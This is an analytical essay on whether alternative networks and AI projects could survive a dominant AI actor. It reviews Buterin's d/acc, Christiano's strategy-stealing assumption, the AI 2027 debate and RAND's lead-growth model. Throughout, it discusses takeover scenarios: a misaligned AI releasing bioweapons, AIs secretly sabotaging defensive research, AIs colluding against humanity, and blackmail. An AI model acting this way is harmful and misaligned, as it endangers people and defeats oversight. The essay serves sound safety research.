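# Can parallel infrastructure survive if one actor holds a decisive capability lead?

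## What the claim says and what would count as survival

Parallel infrastructure means networks, models, hardware or institutions that people build so that they can do without a dominant system they do not trust. Examples include underground publishing in communist Czechoslovakia and the Tor network, which relays web traffic through volunteers' computers to hide who is visiting what. In debates about artificial intelligence, some people offer the idea as a reassurance. If the most powerful AI system turned out to have the wrong aims, or if a small group took control of it, they argue, everyone else could build their own networks, run their own models and buy from their own suppliers.

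In its strongest form, the claim is that parallel infrastructure could survive even if nobody else matches the leader's AI. The argument is that other people would also have AI, perhaps some months behind, and would use it to repair their software, watch for attacks and design replacements for whatever they lost. The leader would have to find and stop every alternative, because its opponents need only one that works. Blocking them would also hurt the leader's own business, which relies on the same cables, chips and online services. Even a large lead in capability might therefore not give the leader control.

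Most of the evidence behind this reasoning comes from experience with censors, police forces and regulators, who were seldom much smarter than the people they were trying to stop. It is unclear how much of it applies to a much smarter opponent.

### Where the claim comes from

"The Net interprets censorship as damage and routes around it" dates from 1993. Quote Investigator's *Quote Origin* (2021) credits the remark to John Gilmore, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, citing Gilmore's website and a book that Howard Rheingold published in September 1993. The attribution is not entirely certain, because *Quote*, a thread on the American Dialect Society's mailing list (ADS-L), records a subsequent comment by Rheingold that Gilmore "later denied being the source".

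Gilmore's explanation of the remark, which Quote Investigator reprints, is narrower than the slogan. He was talking about Usenet, a system of discussion groups in which each computer passed messages on to its neighbours. If one operator dropped messages on a subject he disliked, copies reached everyone else by another path. Gilmore also had in mind the way the internet routes packets of data around a broken cable or a dead machine, but he noted that the routing protocols recover when a censor shuts down an entire node and do not redirect around selective censorship. The machines on either side of a filter that discards only certain traffic still detect a working link. People have to get around that kind of block themselves, and Gilmore thinks the saying has become truer over the years because users keep copying material that somebody threatens to destroy.

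The idea has an older political precursor in an essay that the Czech mathematician and Christian philosopher Václav Benda circulated in May 1978 in samizdat (typescripts that readers copied and passed on by hand). Benda belonged to Charter 77, a group of dissidents who pressed the Czechoslovak government to honour the human rights agreements it had signed. *The Parallel 'Polis'* (Benda, 1991), the English translation of the essay, calls this tactic of taking the authorities at their word a shrewd ploy, but Benda did not think it was enough. He proposed that the dissidents build their own structures in culture, education, information and the economy, with support from abroad.

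Benda's ambitions were modest. He wanted the new structures to make up for what the official ones lacked, "to a limited degree at least", and he wanted people to keep using and humanising the official ones where possible. Colombi (2020), in *Civil Society and Art/Theory Producers as Parallel Polis?*, points out that Benda never settled whether the parallel structures should live beside the state, cooperate with it or confront it. This vagueness helped hold together liberals, socialists and rock musicians, and it also let anarcho-capitalists, the radical left and Christian fundamentalists each claim the idea after 1989. The parallel polis is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because the Charter grew from about 250 signatories to around two thousand by 1989 despite the government's harsh reaction. But its members were supplementing a state that still ran the power stations, and people who wanted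 to do without a dominant AI system might have to replace much more.

Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain network Ethereum, applied the idea to AI. In *My techno-optimism* (2023) he proposed "d/acc", short for defensive acceleration, though the "d" also stands for decentralisation, democracy and differential. The proposal is to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect oneself than to attack others, and to prefer those that work without a powerful central body. In a passage quoted in Nielsen's *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Buterin objected that too many plans to save the world give a small group "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that the group will use it wisely. His model of the alternative was Switzerland, which is easy to trade with and hard to invade.

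Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, applied this to a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity within a few years. He objected that only one side in the scenario gains new powers, while everyone else's economic and defensive abilities stay roughly the same. He conceded that some of his countermeasures look unrealistic in today's world on a short timeline, but argued that they become plausible in a world that already has the technologies the scenario assumes.

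The rival position is that safety comes from having the right people in the lead. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Buterin (2026) disagreed with the blogger Scott Alexander, who had defended a plan in which safety-minded companies widen their lead, pause among themselves at the critical moment and use the time to make their AI safe. Alexander has since replied that his first choice is a mutual pause by everyone, governments included (quoted in Pace, 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). Buterin's alternative combines public access to models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders, as summarised in EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026).

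The claim also has an industry version. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published a manifesto rejecting the idea that the only safe path is "an extreme concentration of power". *decentralization*, Masnick and Beadon's page on the Techdirt blog, includes Masnick's view that Zuckerberg is right about this but is the last person anyone should trust to deliver it.

### Misaligned and captured systems

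People who want a way around a dominant AI have two failures in mind. One is misalignment, in which a system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the view of researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who consider misalignment the likely result of building AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. If such AI is built with anything like present methods, they expect human extinction.

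A captured system, by contrast, obeys a small group against the interests of everyone else. In another passage that Nielsen quotes, Buterin notes that OpenAI could serve over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and worries that the same managerial technology might let a 500-person elite, or even a five-person board, keep tight control of a whole country. In a 2024 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that he took both dangers seriously, and that a naive cure for the first can cause the second. An organisation given all the power to keep AI safe, he warned, becomes a Big Brother "from which there is no escape".

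The difference matters because a captured system still has human masters. They want a working economy, they have rivals, including one another, and their staff leak information. The early Cold War shows how this can weaken a lead. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* describes a period when only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and several senior officers wanted to strike before the Soviet Union caught up. The idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. Eisenhower balked at the number of dead, Soviet spies were already passing home data that guided their country's own programme, and Soviet bombers and missiles later ended the opportunity. This is a single case, and a democracy held the lead, but restraint, rivalry and leaks all depended on people.

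A misaligned system may offer none of those openings. It may not be deterred by casualties, and it may care about the economy only as far as it needs it to function. Whether a weapon is decisive can therefore depend on how much harm its holder will accept. In pimpale's example, which concerns human groups, a bioweapon that kills 99 percent of humanity is not an option for a democratic nation, but a terrorist group might find it acceptable.

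The two failures can also be hard to tell apart. Soldiers and officials are a check on whoever gives them orders, and Buterin noted in 2023 that robot armies would remove that check. As a ruling group automates more of their work, fewer people remain who could refuse or leak, and a captured system looks more like a misaligned one to outsiders. The group may also wrongly believe that it controls its system.

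### Being ahead and being decisively ahead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, quotes the definition, under which an actor must have "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require much more than the ability to destroy, since the holder may also have to be safe from every present and future attack. The advantage also depends on circumstances, because a technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

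Bostrom separated having a decisive advantage from being willing to use it. pimpale combines the two to make the definition easier to check. Under this definition, an actor has a decisive advantage if it has the "unilateral ability and plausible political will" to stop all others from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues developing. This is closely relevant to parallel infrastructure because an independent AI project is the kind of project such an actor would have to stop.

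Being ahead is a much weaker condition than having a decisive lead. A capability lead is the gap between one actor's best AI and everyone else's, usually measured in months, and some actor nearly always has one. Mateusz insists that becoming "merely much more powerful" than a rival is not enough to subjugate it. Whether a lead stays the same size or becomes decisive depends on how AI progress speeds up further progress, which economists have tried to model.

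Neither of the two thresholds fully determines whether parallel infrastructure survives. An actor without a decisive advantage can still destroy a particular network, as ordinary governments sometimes do, and an actor with one may leave a network alone because it does not care about it.

### Three senses of survival

An alternative may survive because its opponent tolerates it. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, number between tens and hundreds and have only stone-age technology. They have responded violently to attempts at contact, and the outside world has largely left them alone. Mateusz uses the island to show that even an enormous technological gap does not let the stronger side impose its will without doing unacceptable moral harm, but grants that industrialised countries had little to gain there. Either way, outsiders decide whether the islanders are left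 alone. The islanders' spears would not protect them if outsiders lost their scruples or found something they wanted on the island.

An alternative may also survive because suppressing it would take more resources than the stronger side is willing to commit. The United States was by all measures stronger than its opponents in Afghanistan, and it still failed to get the government it wanted. Mateusz counts Vietnam and Iraq as failures of the same kind. In this case the weaker side has some influence over the outcome, because its resistance adds to the resources needed. The comparison is limited, though, because changing who governs a country is harder than cutting off a network, where the attacker needs nobody's consent and only has to stop the traffic. The resources needed can also change, since an opponent with better AI could search, break into and imitate things with far fewer resources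 than any army or censor has needed so far.

The last possibility is that an opponent cannot suppress the alternative, however hard it tries. Gilmore's Usenet operator could delete every message that reached his own machine, but no amount of extra effort there would have stopped copies from travelling by other routes. He failed because he controlled only part of the network, and an opponent who controlled all the machines would not have faced that obstacle. Claims that a system is impossible to shut down usually rest on an unstated assumption that the opponent's control is limited in this way.

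In all three cases, survival is a matter of scale. A network that keeps a few hundred enthusiasts in touch has survived, and so has one that a whole country can rely on. Benda would have been content with something closer to the small network. The claim about AI is that people in general could do without the dominant system, so it requires something closer to the large one.

### Four conditions

For anything sturdier than tolerance, the claim leans on four conditions.

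One is a refuge, a place, jurisdiction or network outside the opponent's reach from which somebody can supply the alternative. When Egypt's government cut off the internet in January 2011, people there used working telephone lines to dial up internet providers abroad, many of them in the United States, according to a report in *The Atlantic* relayed by Weblogsky's *Routing around suppression* (2011). The everyday tool for reaching a refuge is a proxy, a computer that fetches web pages or passes on messages for somebody else, so that a censor watching the user's line sees a connection to the proxy and not to the forbidden site. Once the censor learns the proxy's address, it can block that too, so the people who run proxies have to keep finding new ones. These methods all require somewhere beyond the opponent's reach. There are plenty of such places when the opponent is a national government,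 but there might not be if its reach is worldwide.

Another condition is that blocking the alternative would cause a lot of collateral damage. If it shares cables, data centres or software with things the opponent needs, the opponent cannot block it without hurting itself. For example, a government that cuts off a large cloud provider to silence one application also takes down the shops, banks and hospitals that rent computers there. This protection depends on what the opponent values. The people who control a captured system probably want the shops to stay open, but a misaligned system might not care, or might care only until it had built its own replacements.

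The defenders also need tools close to the opponent's. Buterin's answer to *AI 2027* assumes this when it gives both sides the benefit of new technology. Open-weight models are the most likely source of such tools. An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an answer. The developers of an open-weight model publish its weights as a file that anyone can download and run on their own machines. They cannot withdraw the file from people who have downloaded it, and users need no permission to keep running the model. But a downloaded model does not improve by itself, so it falls further behind with each new release from the leader. Defenders could also get tools from the leading system or train their own on its answers, but if that system is misaligned, the tools or answers it supplies could be poor.

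The remaining condition is a continuing supply of hardware and energy. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but making a new one requires a training run, in which computers feed the model enormous amounts of text and other data and repeatedly make small adjustments to its weights so that its answers improve. Training the strongest models takes many thousands of specialised chips, running for weeks or months, and a great deal of electricity. Using a finished model also takes power and chips, which eventually wear out.

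ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025) reports that Buterin suggested slowing AI with a worldwide "soft pause" that would work through industrial hardware and cut available computing power by 90 to 99 percent. He meant it as a safety measure, but an opponent who gained control of the mechanism could apply the cut to everyone except itself.

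## Arguments about whether the weaker side can hold its share of power

If people who wanted to do without a misaligned AI noticed the problem early, they would still own most of the world's money, land, factories and computers, while the AI controlled only a little of each. There is a mathematical argument that a majority holder can keep its share against a much cleverer opponent, as long as it can do whatever the opponent does.

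### The symmetry argument

The argument starts from a result by the AI researcher Jessica Taylor, whose *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games* analyses games that divide a fixed prize among players. Each player picks an action, and the players' shares, which add up to one, depend on everyone's actions and some unknown fact about the world. The rules treat all players alike, so two players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

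Suppose there are 100 players, one of them an AI and the rest human. The humans learn how the AI chooses its action, including the odds it uses if it chooses at random, and each of them independently chooses in the same way. The rules treat all players alike and everyone now uses the same method, so the AI has no advantage. Each player can expect 1 percent of the prize, and the humans together can expect 99 percent. Taylor's general theorem shows that any coalition with at least (m − 1)/m of the players can secure at least that fraction of the prize. It can do so by forming m − 1 groups, each the size of the opposing side.

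A slim majority gets a weaker guarantee. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that even a coalition with nearly two-thirds of the players may not be able to get more than half the prize. Suppose five people each pick red or blue, and everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, which the smaller group shares. Two allies who always pick different colours will come out ahead of the other three. Two of those three can do the same, but the third is then always in the larger group and loses money to the other four over time.

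The result also does not protect a minority. Taylor describes another symmetric game in which only the players who match the most popular action win anything. A majority can secretly agree on one action out of a hundred, leaving outsiders to guess and expect about 1 percent of the prize at most. This is a serious limitation for parallel infrastructure, whose builders may well be the minority. If the dominant system already controls most of the resources, the symmetry argument gives them no assurance.

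Two of the theorem's conditions are also hard to meet outside a game. The majority has to know the opponent's policy, and Taylor concedes that a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. The majority also has to copy that policy, but copying the opponent's moves may not help, because the best way to gain resources depends on where an actor is and what it already has. The majority would have to copy how the opponent turns its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor leaves open how anyone could work that out.

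### Christiano's assumption

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) applies the argument to a world in which misaligned AI controls 1 percent of resources and humans control 99 percent. Christiano had to assume that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains them about as much "flexible influence". This is influence that people can acquire now and decide later how to use, since they do not yet know what they want in the long run.

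"Strategy stealing" is a term from game theory. In Christiano's version, the humans have an aligned AI, meaning one that pursues the aims of the people it works for. It can find good plans by whatever procedure the misaligned AI would use, so it doesn't need to spy. Christiano argues that most ways of gaining resources work for any owner, so the aligned AI could do the same profitable things and direct the money to the humans.

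Written out as premises, the argument is:

1. Humans start with most of the resources.
2. They can organise themselves into groups that each match the AI's resources and act as effectively as it does.
3. Each group can find and carry out plans as good as the AI's.
4. The resulting influence is as useful for human purposes as for the AI's.
5. The contest only divides up a prize, so nobody gains by threatening to destroy it.

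If all five hold, humans should end up with about 99 percent of the influence. Christiano thinks the assumption "isn't really true" but is close enough to reason with, and he lists eleven ways it could fail.

### Where copying breaks down

Christiano considers the lack of an aligned AI the most important failure. If people can build clever AIs but cannot make them serve human aims, they have no means of copying others' strategies. His example is a world where every smart AI inevitably wants to fill the universe with paperclips. Building one is then an excellent plan for someone who wants paperclips but a terrible plan for everyone else. In the comments on Christiano's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah questioned the first premise for a related reason. Shah worries about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment and deploy the AIs anyway, and he would expect the AIs to get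 most of the resources in those scenarios.

People with a loyal AI might still be unable to use it as freely as their opponent uses its own. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing*, an unsigned essay, distinguishes between being unable to think of a strategy and being unable to carry it out. A person may understand that the Go program AlphaGo searches through huge numbers of possible continuations, but cannot do that search without a computer. Similarly, defenders who know exactly how a rival trains its models will struggle to do the same without the engineers and chips.

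Wei Dai, another commenter, saw a deeper problem with Christiano's aim of making AI corrigible, which roughly means that it leaves people able to correct it and stay in control. An AI that respects its user's wishes may also defer to the user's mistakes, which a misaligned rival could exploit. Wei Dai compared this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. The human may notice that the opponent is taking better positions, but can only respond by handing every move over to an AI of their own.

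Christiano replied that users need not give narrow orders such as starting a car company. They could ask their AI to make money and keep them in control of it, and leave the planning to the AI. Wei Dai was not persuaded that an AI could plan this well and still defer to its user, and Christiano stopped replying for lack of time. The dispute matters in practice to anyone building an alternative network, because it will react slowly if its operators check every decision, but if they check nothing, its users have to trust yet another AI.

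Humans are also at a disadvantage because their bodies are vulnerable. A misaligned AI could threaten to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people rely on for food, and people could not make the same threat. Christiano notes that the asymmetry might also favor humans, because machines rely on complex infrastructure.

An attacker could also try to change people's minds. If an aligned AI takes its aims from whatever its user wants, changing what the user wants redirects the AI. People could defend themselves by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano suspects that they would accept physical isolation from anything dangerous much more readily than losing contact with each other. This defence is especially impractical for a parallel communications network, because its users joined to talk to people.

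Threats undermine the fifth premise. Christiano imagines a world in which 99 percent of agents hold one set of values and 1 percent hold another. The small group might be able to threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half. The large group can't make an equivalent threat, because it would risk its own 99 percent. Lukas Finnveden pointed out in the comments that Taylor's argument holds only for games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Real conflicts can leave everyone worse off, which is why this kind of blackmail can work.

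The second premise requires coordination. AIs whose goals are easy to write down might merge them into one explicit compromise and act as an efficient coalition, while humans fail to form 99 coalitions of the same quality. Christiano does not expect this to be a big problem. People who disagree could hold lotteries to concentrate influence, divide up what they jointly produce or vote to forbid certain uses of it, though he adds that many of these methods work much better among people who already trust one another. In the comments he also acknowledged that people might simply give their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, a failure he had left off his list.

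Christiano doubts that a large coalition of humans would have to copy anything, because "a majority can simply stop a minority" from doing harm. This protects people who distrust the AI only while they are the majority. A dominant system that held most of the world's computers and weapons could stop them in the same way.

### A toy calculation

The following calculation illustrates how much the third premise matters, but it is not a forecast. Suppose the AI has 1 unit of resources and humans have 99. Humans turn each unit into one unit of influence, and the AI turns each unit into k. The AI's share of all influence is then k/(k + 99), which is 1 percent at k = 1, 9 percent at k = 10, 50 percent at k = 100 and 91 percent at k = 1,000.

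The starting point matters just as much, as the same sum for larger holdings shows:

| AI's share of resources | AI's share of influence at k = 10 | at k = 100 | at k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

An AI with 1 percent of resources would have to be a thousand times as effective as humans to get nine-tenths of the influence, but an AI with half the resources would have to be only ten times as effective. A company whose AI runs much of the economy is closer to the second case.

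The advantage can come from priorities rather than intelligence. In one of Christiano's examples, the AI spends all its resources on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of theirs on it and the rest on living their lives. He suggests that the AI might then end up with about 10 percent of the influence instead of 1 percent, roughly what the formula gives for k = 10.

The calculation treats k as fixed, but a lasting difference in growth rates is worse for the weaker side. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of an investor who starts with $100 and accidentally hands half of it to a competitor. The competitor then triples its money every year, while the investor doubles theirs. The competitor has 88 percent of the combined total after five years and 98 percent after ten, even though the investor loses no more money. These calculations also leave out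 attacks, in which one side destroys or takes what the other has. How large k would be in practice depends partly on how many years of ordinary progress an AI developer can fit into a lead of a few months, which is a question for economic models.

### The second-strongest AI

Buterin's July 2025 reply to *AI 2027* uses a similar idea without the game theory. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published the scenario that April. In its bleaker ending, a system called Consensus-1 gains control of the world. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones to kill the survivors.

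Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields and forests with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to install sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings in the meantime. He estimates that better air could reduce the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediately telling infected people to isolate by a factor of 3, and a crude boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission by a factor of 18, which he thinks is enough to stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. These are rough guesses, and an AI would presumably design its pathogen with the filters in mind. But Buterin also expects continuous genetic sequencing of environmental samples to reveal an unfamiliar virus before it spread worldwide.

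He does not expect humans to win such a war cleanly, but he hopes that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI already in a comfortable position from attacking. This seems plausible for an AI that would lose little by waiting, and less so for one that expects people to catch it and shut it down.

Buterin says these defences will protect more than "a small community of hobbyists" only if three conditions hold. The first is that local authorities, whether human or AI, run physical security and are not all controlled by the leading system. He thinks this may or may not hold, because governments might lazily come to depend on one contractor such as Palantir, or they might combine open-source technology with systems they develop locally.

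The second is that the leading AI cannot hack every country's or city's defences at once. Buterin admits that he is more optimistic here than most security experts. If only the attacker had a superhuman bug finder, it would find many bugs, but developers who also have one can run it on their code before releasing it. His evidence, a chart of falling bug rates compiled by an AI research tool, is weak. *AI 2027* imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking at 2,400 times human speed, and Buterin argues that if these could not write secure software for the systems keeping people alive, superintelligence must be weaker than the scenario supposes. This is a fair point about what is technically possible, but it does not help defenders much if the copies all work for the leader. Tests with AI attackers can partly settle whether defenders do well in practice.

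The third is that the leader does not dominate the information environment so thoroughly that nobody wants to build defences. Buterin wants media to be less centralised and people to have an AI on their own devices that acts in their interest and warns them about manipulation. He gives as an early example a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. Getting everyone to use such tools within a few years would be very difficult, so he would settle for equipping the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

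Near the end of the essay, Buterin concedes that defence is unrealistic in worlds where "one actor gets very far ahead" and nobody else even roughly keeps up. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, he had described how this could happen. If every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens, and if there is a sudden leap, whoever makes it first may be able to take over. His argument is therefore a case for preventing a decisive lead, and does not show that parallel infrastructure could survive one. To prevent it, he recommends spreading the technology, slowing the most advanced AI through treaties on hardware, and giving up the idea that the United States must win a race against China.

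### Who would build the defences

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong and answered it passage by passage. His main objection is that nobody in the bleak ending has a loyal AI to defend them. OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, wrongly believes it has solved alignment. Its Chinese rival has been racing just as hard, so the second-strongest AI is misaligned as well. An academic or a small company might work out how to make a trustworthy AI in 2028, but Kokotajlo thinks this would be too late, and that OpenBrain's AI might hold them back with regulation and distractions.

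Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, added that all of Buterin's defensive technologies would come from AI. If the best AIs were allied and one invention would stop them, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Demski doubted that having hundreds of leading companies would solve this, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. This is a serious problem for the idea of routing around a misaligned system, because models that people own separately and run on separate machines might still all go wrong in the same way.

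The researcher Tom Davidson thought that sabotage of this kind would be hard to hide. A worried company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own 50. If the experts found an excellent idea that the AI had missed, the company would have some evidence of misalignment and could train the AI not to hold back. Kokotajlo replied that outsiders can easily think of things OpenAI should do to avoid concentrating power in its own hands, and that OpenAI does not do them, but people cannot agree on whether this is sinister. He argued that an AI could likewise run an impressive range of defensive projects and neglect only those that would stop it.

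Finnveden replied that a company's whole staff would have far more influence over its AI than a few non-profits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this for a company united in distrusting its AI, but he had been imagining one where the leadership trusted the AI and only a few junior employees were suspicious. How well Davidson's check works therefore depends on whether anyone with authority wants to run it.

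Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that people would build defences in time even if they could. He asked where he could find an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built one before the problem appeared. He also noted that governments did not shut down laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after Covid-19. Two examples do not show that defenders are always late, but people put off precautions like Buterin's filters and sensors, which are useful only if they are already in place.

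### How big a lead is too big

Kokotajlo agreed that a rival with a friendly AI could foil any particular plan, including the bioweapon, if it prepared carefully. But he thought a six-month lead would probably be too much to overcome, since the stronger AI could think of a different plan or undermine the preparations. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier. Even then, he expected making an AI trustworthy to set a careful company back by more than three months.

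Davidson thought six months would be fine, because building large amounts of physical infrastructure and carrying out a takeover would both take years. The two may have different attacks in mind. If the leader needs robot factories before it can overpower anyone, a rival has time to notice and respond. But breaking into a rival's computers requires no new factories, and a leader that did this early could prevent the slower contest.

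They were also using different standards of success. Kokotajlo conceded that defences might prevent a sudden knockout and that real events would probably be messier than his scenario. But he pointed out that even if France's power grid were immune to superintelligent hacking, the country would still have to face an enormous force of robots and drones built by the world's two largest economies. A parallel network that was secure against hacking could likewise still depend on physical defence against soldiers.

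### Deals among AIs

Finnveden and Davidson then debated whether several misaligned AIs would keep each other in check. Finnveden expected the AIs to cooperate, overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why they would not make deals with humans instead. A single AI that changed sides could expose the others, and humans could offer it a reward backed by courts that humans have reasons to uphold. AIs plotting a coup would be breaking the law and lying, which would give them little reason to trust each other's promises. Another commenter suggested that an AI might prefer 80 percent of everything in a deal with humans to a third in a deal with two other AIs.

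Finnveden supported offering deals but thought it less than 50% likely that people would credibly promise AIs a large share of future resources. Davidson replied that an AI with modest goals might settle for much less, and that a few people could provide that much without waiting for all of humanity to agree. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, argued that humans could not enforce a bargain with a superintelligence and that any tools it gave them for checking its honesty would have some hidden flaw. This objection is hard to answer if the AIs are vastly more intelligent than people. It is weaker if they are only somewhat ahead, because people might still be able to check the evidence such AIs give against one another.

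### What each side has to assume

Buterin's argument requires that at least one strong AI works for its users, that the leader's head start is short compared with the time it takes to turn intelligence into physical power, and that defenders start building before they are attacked. Kokotajlo and Demski's argument requires that the first very capable AIs are misaligned without their developers realising it, and that every close competitor is also misaligned or has merged with the leader. Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write a short alternative scenario, and predicted that Buterin would get stuck explaining who builds the loyal defensive AIs before OpenBrain's AI can undermine them.

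Kokotajlo agrees with Buterin that hostility to open source is becoming riskier, and that building a single dominant AI and hoping it is aligned is not the only path. But he disagrees that society can rely on what Buterin calls armouring the sheep instead of hunting the wolves. He notes that people deal with murder mostly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour is not feasible. He would prefer an international agreement on how countries develop AI.

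The objection that there is no loyal AI applies mainly if the AI is misaligned. A small group that controls a captured system must have found a way to make an AI obey. If others discovered or stole the method, they could have loyal AIs too, and their prospects would then depend more on the size of the lead and on who had the chips. Members of the group could also catch any plague they released, which makes it a less attractive weapon for them.

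Buterin returned to the subject in November 2026, this time describing his confidence in all of his views as medium. He criticised "Plan C", Alexander's proposal that safety-minded companies should widen their lead. He cited an older essay in which Alexander favoured methods such as reasoned debate, which work better for people who are right, over methods such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Buterin considers Plan C the opposite of this ideal because in practice it amounts to the same race that openly nationalistic technologists want. According to EconoTimes, he also warned that if several laboratories tried it, each might see the others as a threat. He argued that publishing model weights would reduce closed laboratories' advantage and give more people access to defensive tools. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) adds that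 he wants to split model weights, presumably so that no single party holds a complete model.

This follows from what he conceded in 2025. If nobody can defend themselves once one actor is far ahead, then a company that deliberately gets far ahead, even with good intentions, leaves everyone without a fallback if its own AI is misaligned.

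## Economic models of whether a lead shrinks or grows

Technological leads have usually shrunk. Britain once dominated industrial machinery and the United States once dominated semiconductors, until rivals copied their methods or developed their own. An AI lead might grow instead if the leader's AI speeds up its research, or if its profits buy more computers than anyone else can afford. People who rely on weaker AI would then fall further behind, even if their systems kept improving.

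*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models the conditions under which a lead shrinks or grows. Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, uses the title phrase for a lead that widens by itself until the follower cannot close it with any realistic policy. The concept is an economic counterpart to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage.

### How the RAND model works

The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, each of which can be one country or several. Four gaps separate them:

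- T, technology: how capable each bloc's AI is.
- D, deployment: how widely its economy uses that AI.
- H, hardware: how much it has in chips, data centres and power to run AI on.
- K, capital: how much it has in other machines and buildings.

Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the blocs are level, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Together they determine Y, the gap in income per person:

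Y = 0.3K + 0.7(T + D)

Three more equations give the yearly change in technology, deployment and hardware:

- Change in T = aT + bD
- Change in D = cT + dD − s(D − H)
- Change in H = mY + hH

The most important number is a. If a is −0.14, the follower halves a technology gap in about five years by copying. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion. The leader also learns from using its AI widely (b), finds more uses for AI as it gets better (c) and spends some of its extra income on hardware (m). Both d and h are negative because followers also catch up in deployment and hardware.

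The term with s applies only when D is larger than H, that is, when the leader lacks the hardware to use its AI as widely as it would like. In that case, H also replaces D in the equations for income and technology, because AI without chips to run on brings in no income and its developers learn nothing from it.

The capital gap, K, depends on the other gaps. Sytsma ran the model with investors who respond immediately, so K equals the productivity gap, and again with slower investment, where K moves 7 to 12 percent of the way towards Y each year. The model also gives the leader a temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware, which lasts 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fades.

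What happens after that depends on the feedbacks. If hardware is plentiful, the blocs converge only when both of these conditions hold:

- a + d < 0
- ad > bc

The second condition compares how fast the follower catches up (ad) with how strongly technology and deployment reinforce each other (bc). In one of Sytsma's examples, a and d are both −0.25, b is 0.05 and c is 0.1, so ad is 0.0625, bc is 0.005, and the gap closes. In another, a and d are both −0.2, and b and c are both 0.9, so ad is 0.04, bc is 0.81, and the gap widens even though the follower copies quickly.

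If hardware is scarce, the main condition for convergence becomes a(h + m) > bm. A shortage slows the leader at first, but eventually helps a leader that can keep outspending the follower on chips, because the follower remains short of hardware for longer. Slow investment gives the follower more time, but it cannot make a widening gap close when hardware is plentiful.

### What the simulations found

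Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, so Sytsma drew 4,000 random sets from wide ranges and simulated 20 years with each. With a three-month head start and slow investment, 39 percent of runs ended with the leader's income at least 100 times the follower's and the blocs still diverging. With a two-year head start and fast investment, 62 percent did. Two blocs that started level would reach a 100-fold gap in 20 years if the leader grew about 26 percentage points faster every year.

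Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942, or 96 percent, included an intelligence explosion. The other 82 reached it by accumulation alone. In 80, the leader kept reinvesting its income in hardware, and in the other two it relied on learning from wide use. Sytsma's shorter article about the report, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time of about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and about 14.5 years without one. The fastest explosions took about three years.

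The overall share of 40 to 60 percent depends heavily on the ranges. Sytsma let a vary evenly between −0.30 and 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs should have had a positive a. Since d is always negative, a positive a makes ad negative, and the second condition cannot hold. The condition for scarce hardware fails in the same way, so these runs had to diverge whatever the other values were. Of the roughly 1,500 runs with a negative a, more than half converged and 82, or between 5 and 6 percent, reached a hundredfold gap.

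The simulations are therefore good evidence that a lead can become permanent if AI speeds up AI progress strongly enough, but they provide little evidence of how likely that is. Even the upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma started from an estimate that software improvements are equivalent to doubling computing power every six months, assumed that automated research would quadruple that pace, and counted half of the extra progress towards general technology. Finally, Sytsma assumed that a quarter of the resulting advantage survives copying. A smaller fraction would lower the limit proportionally.

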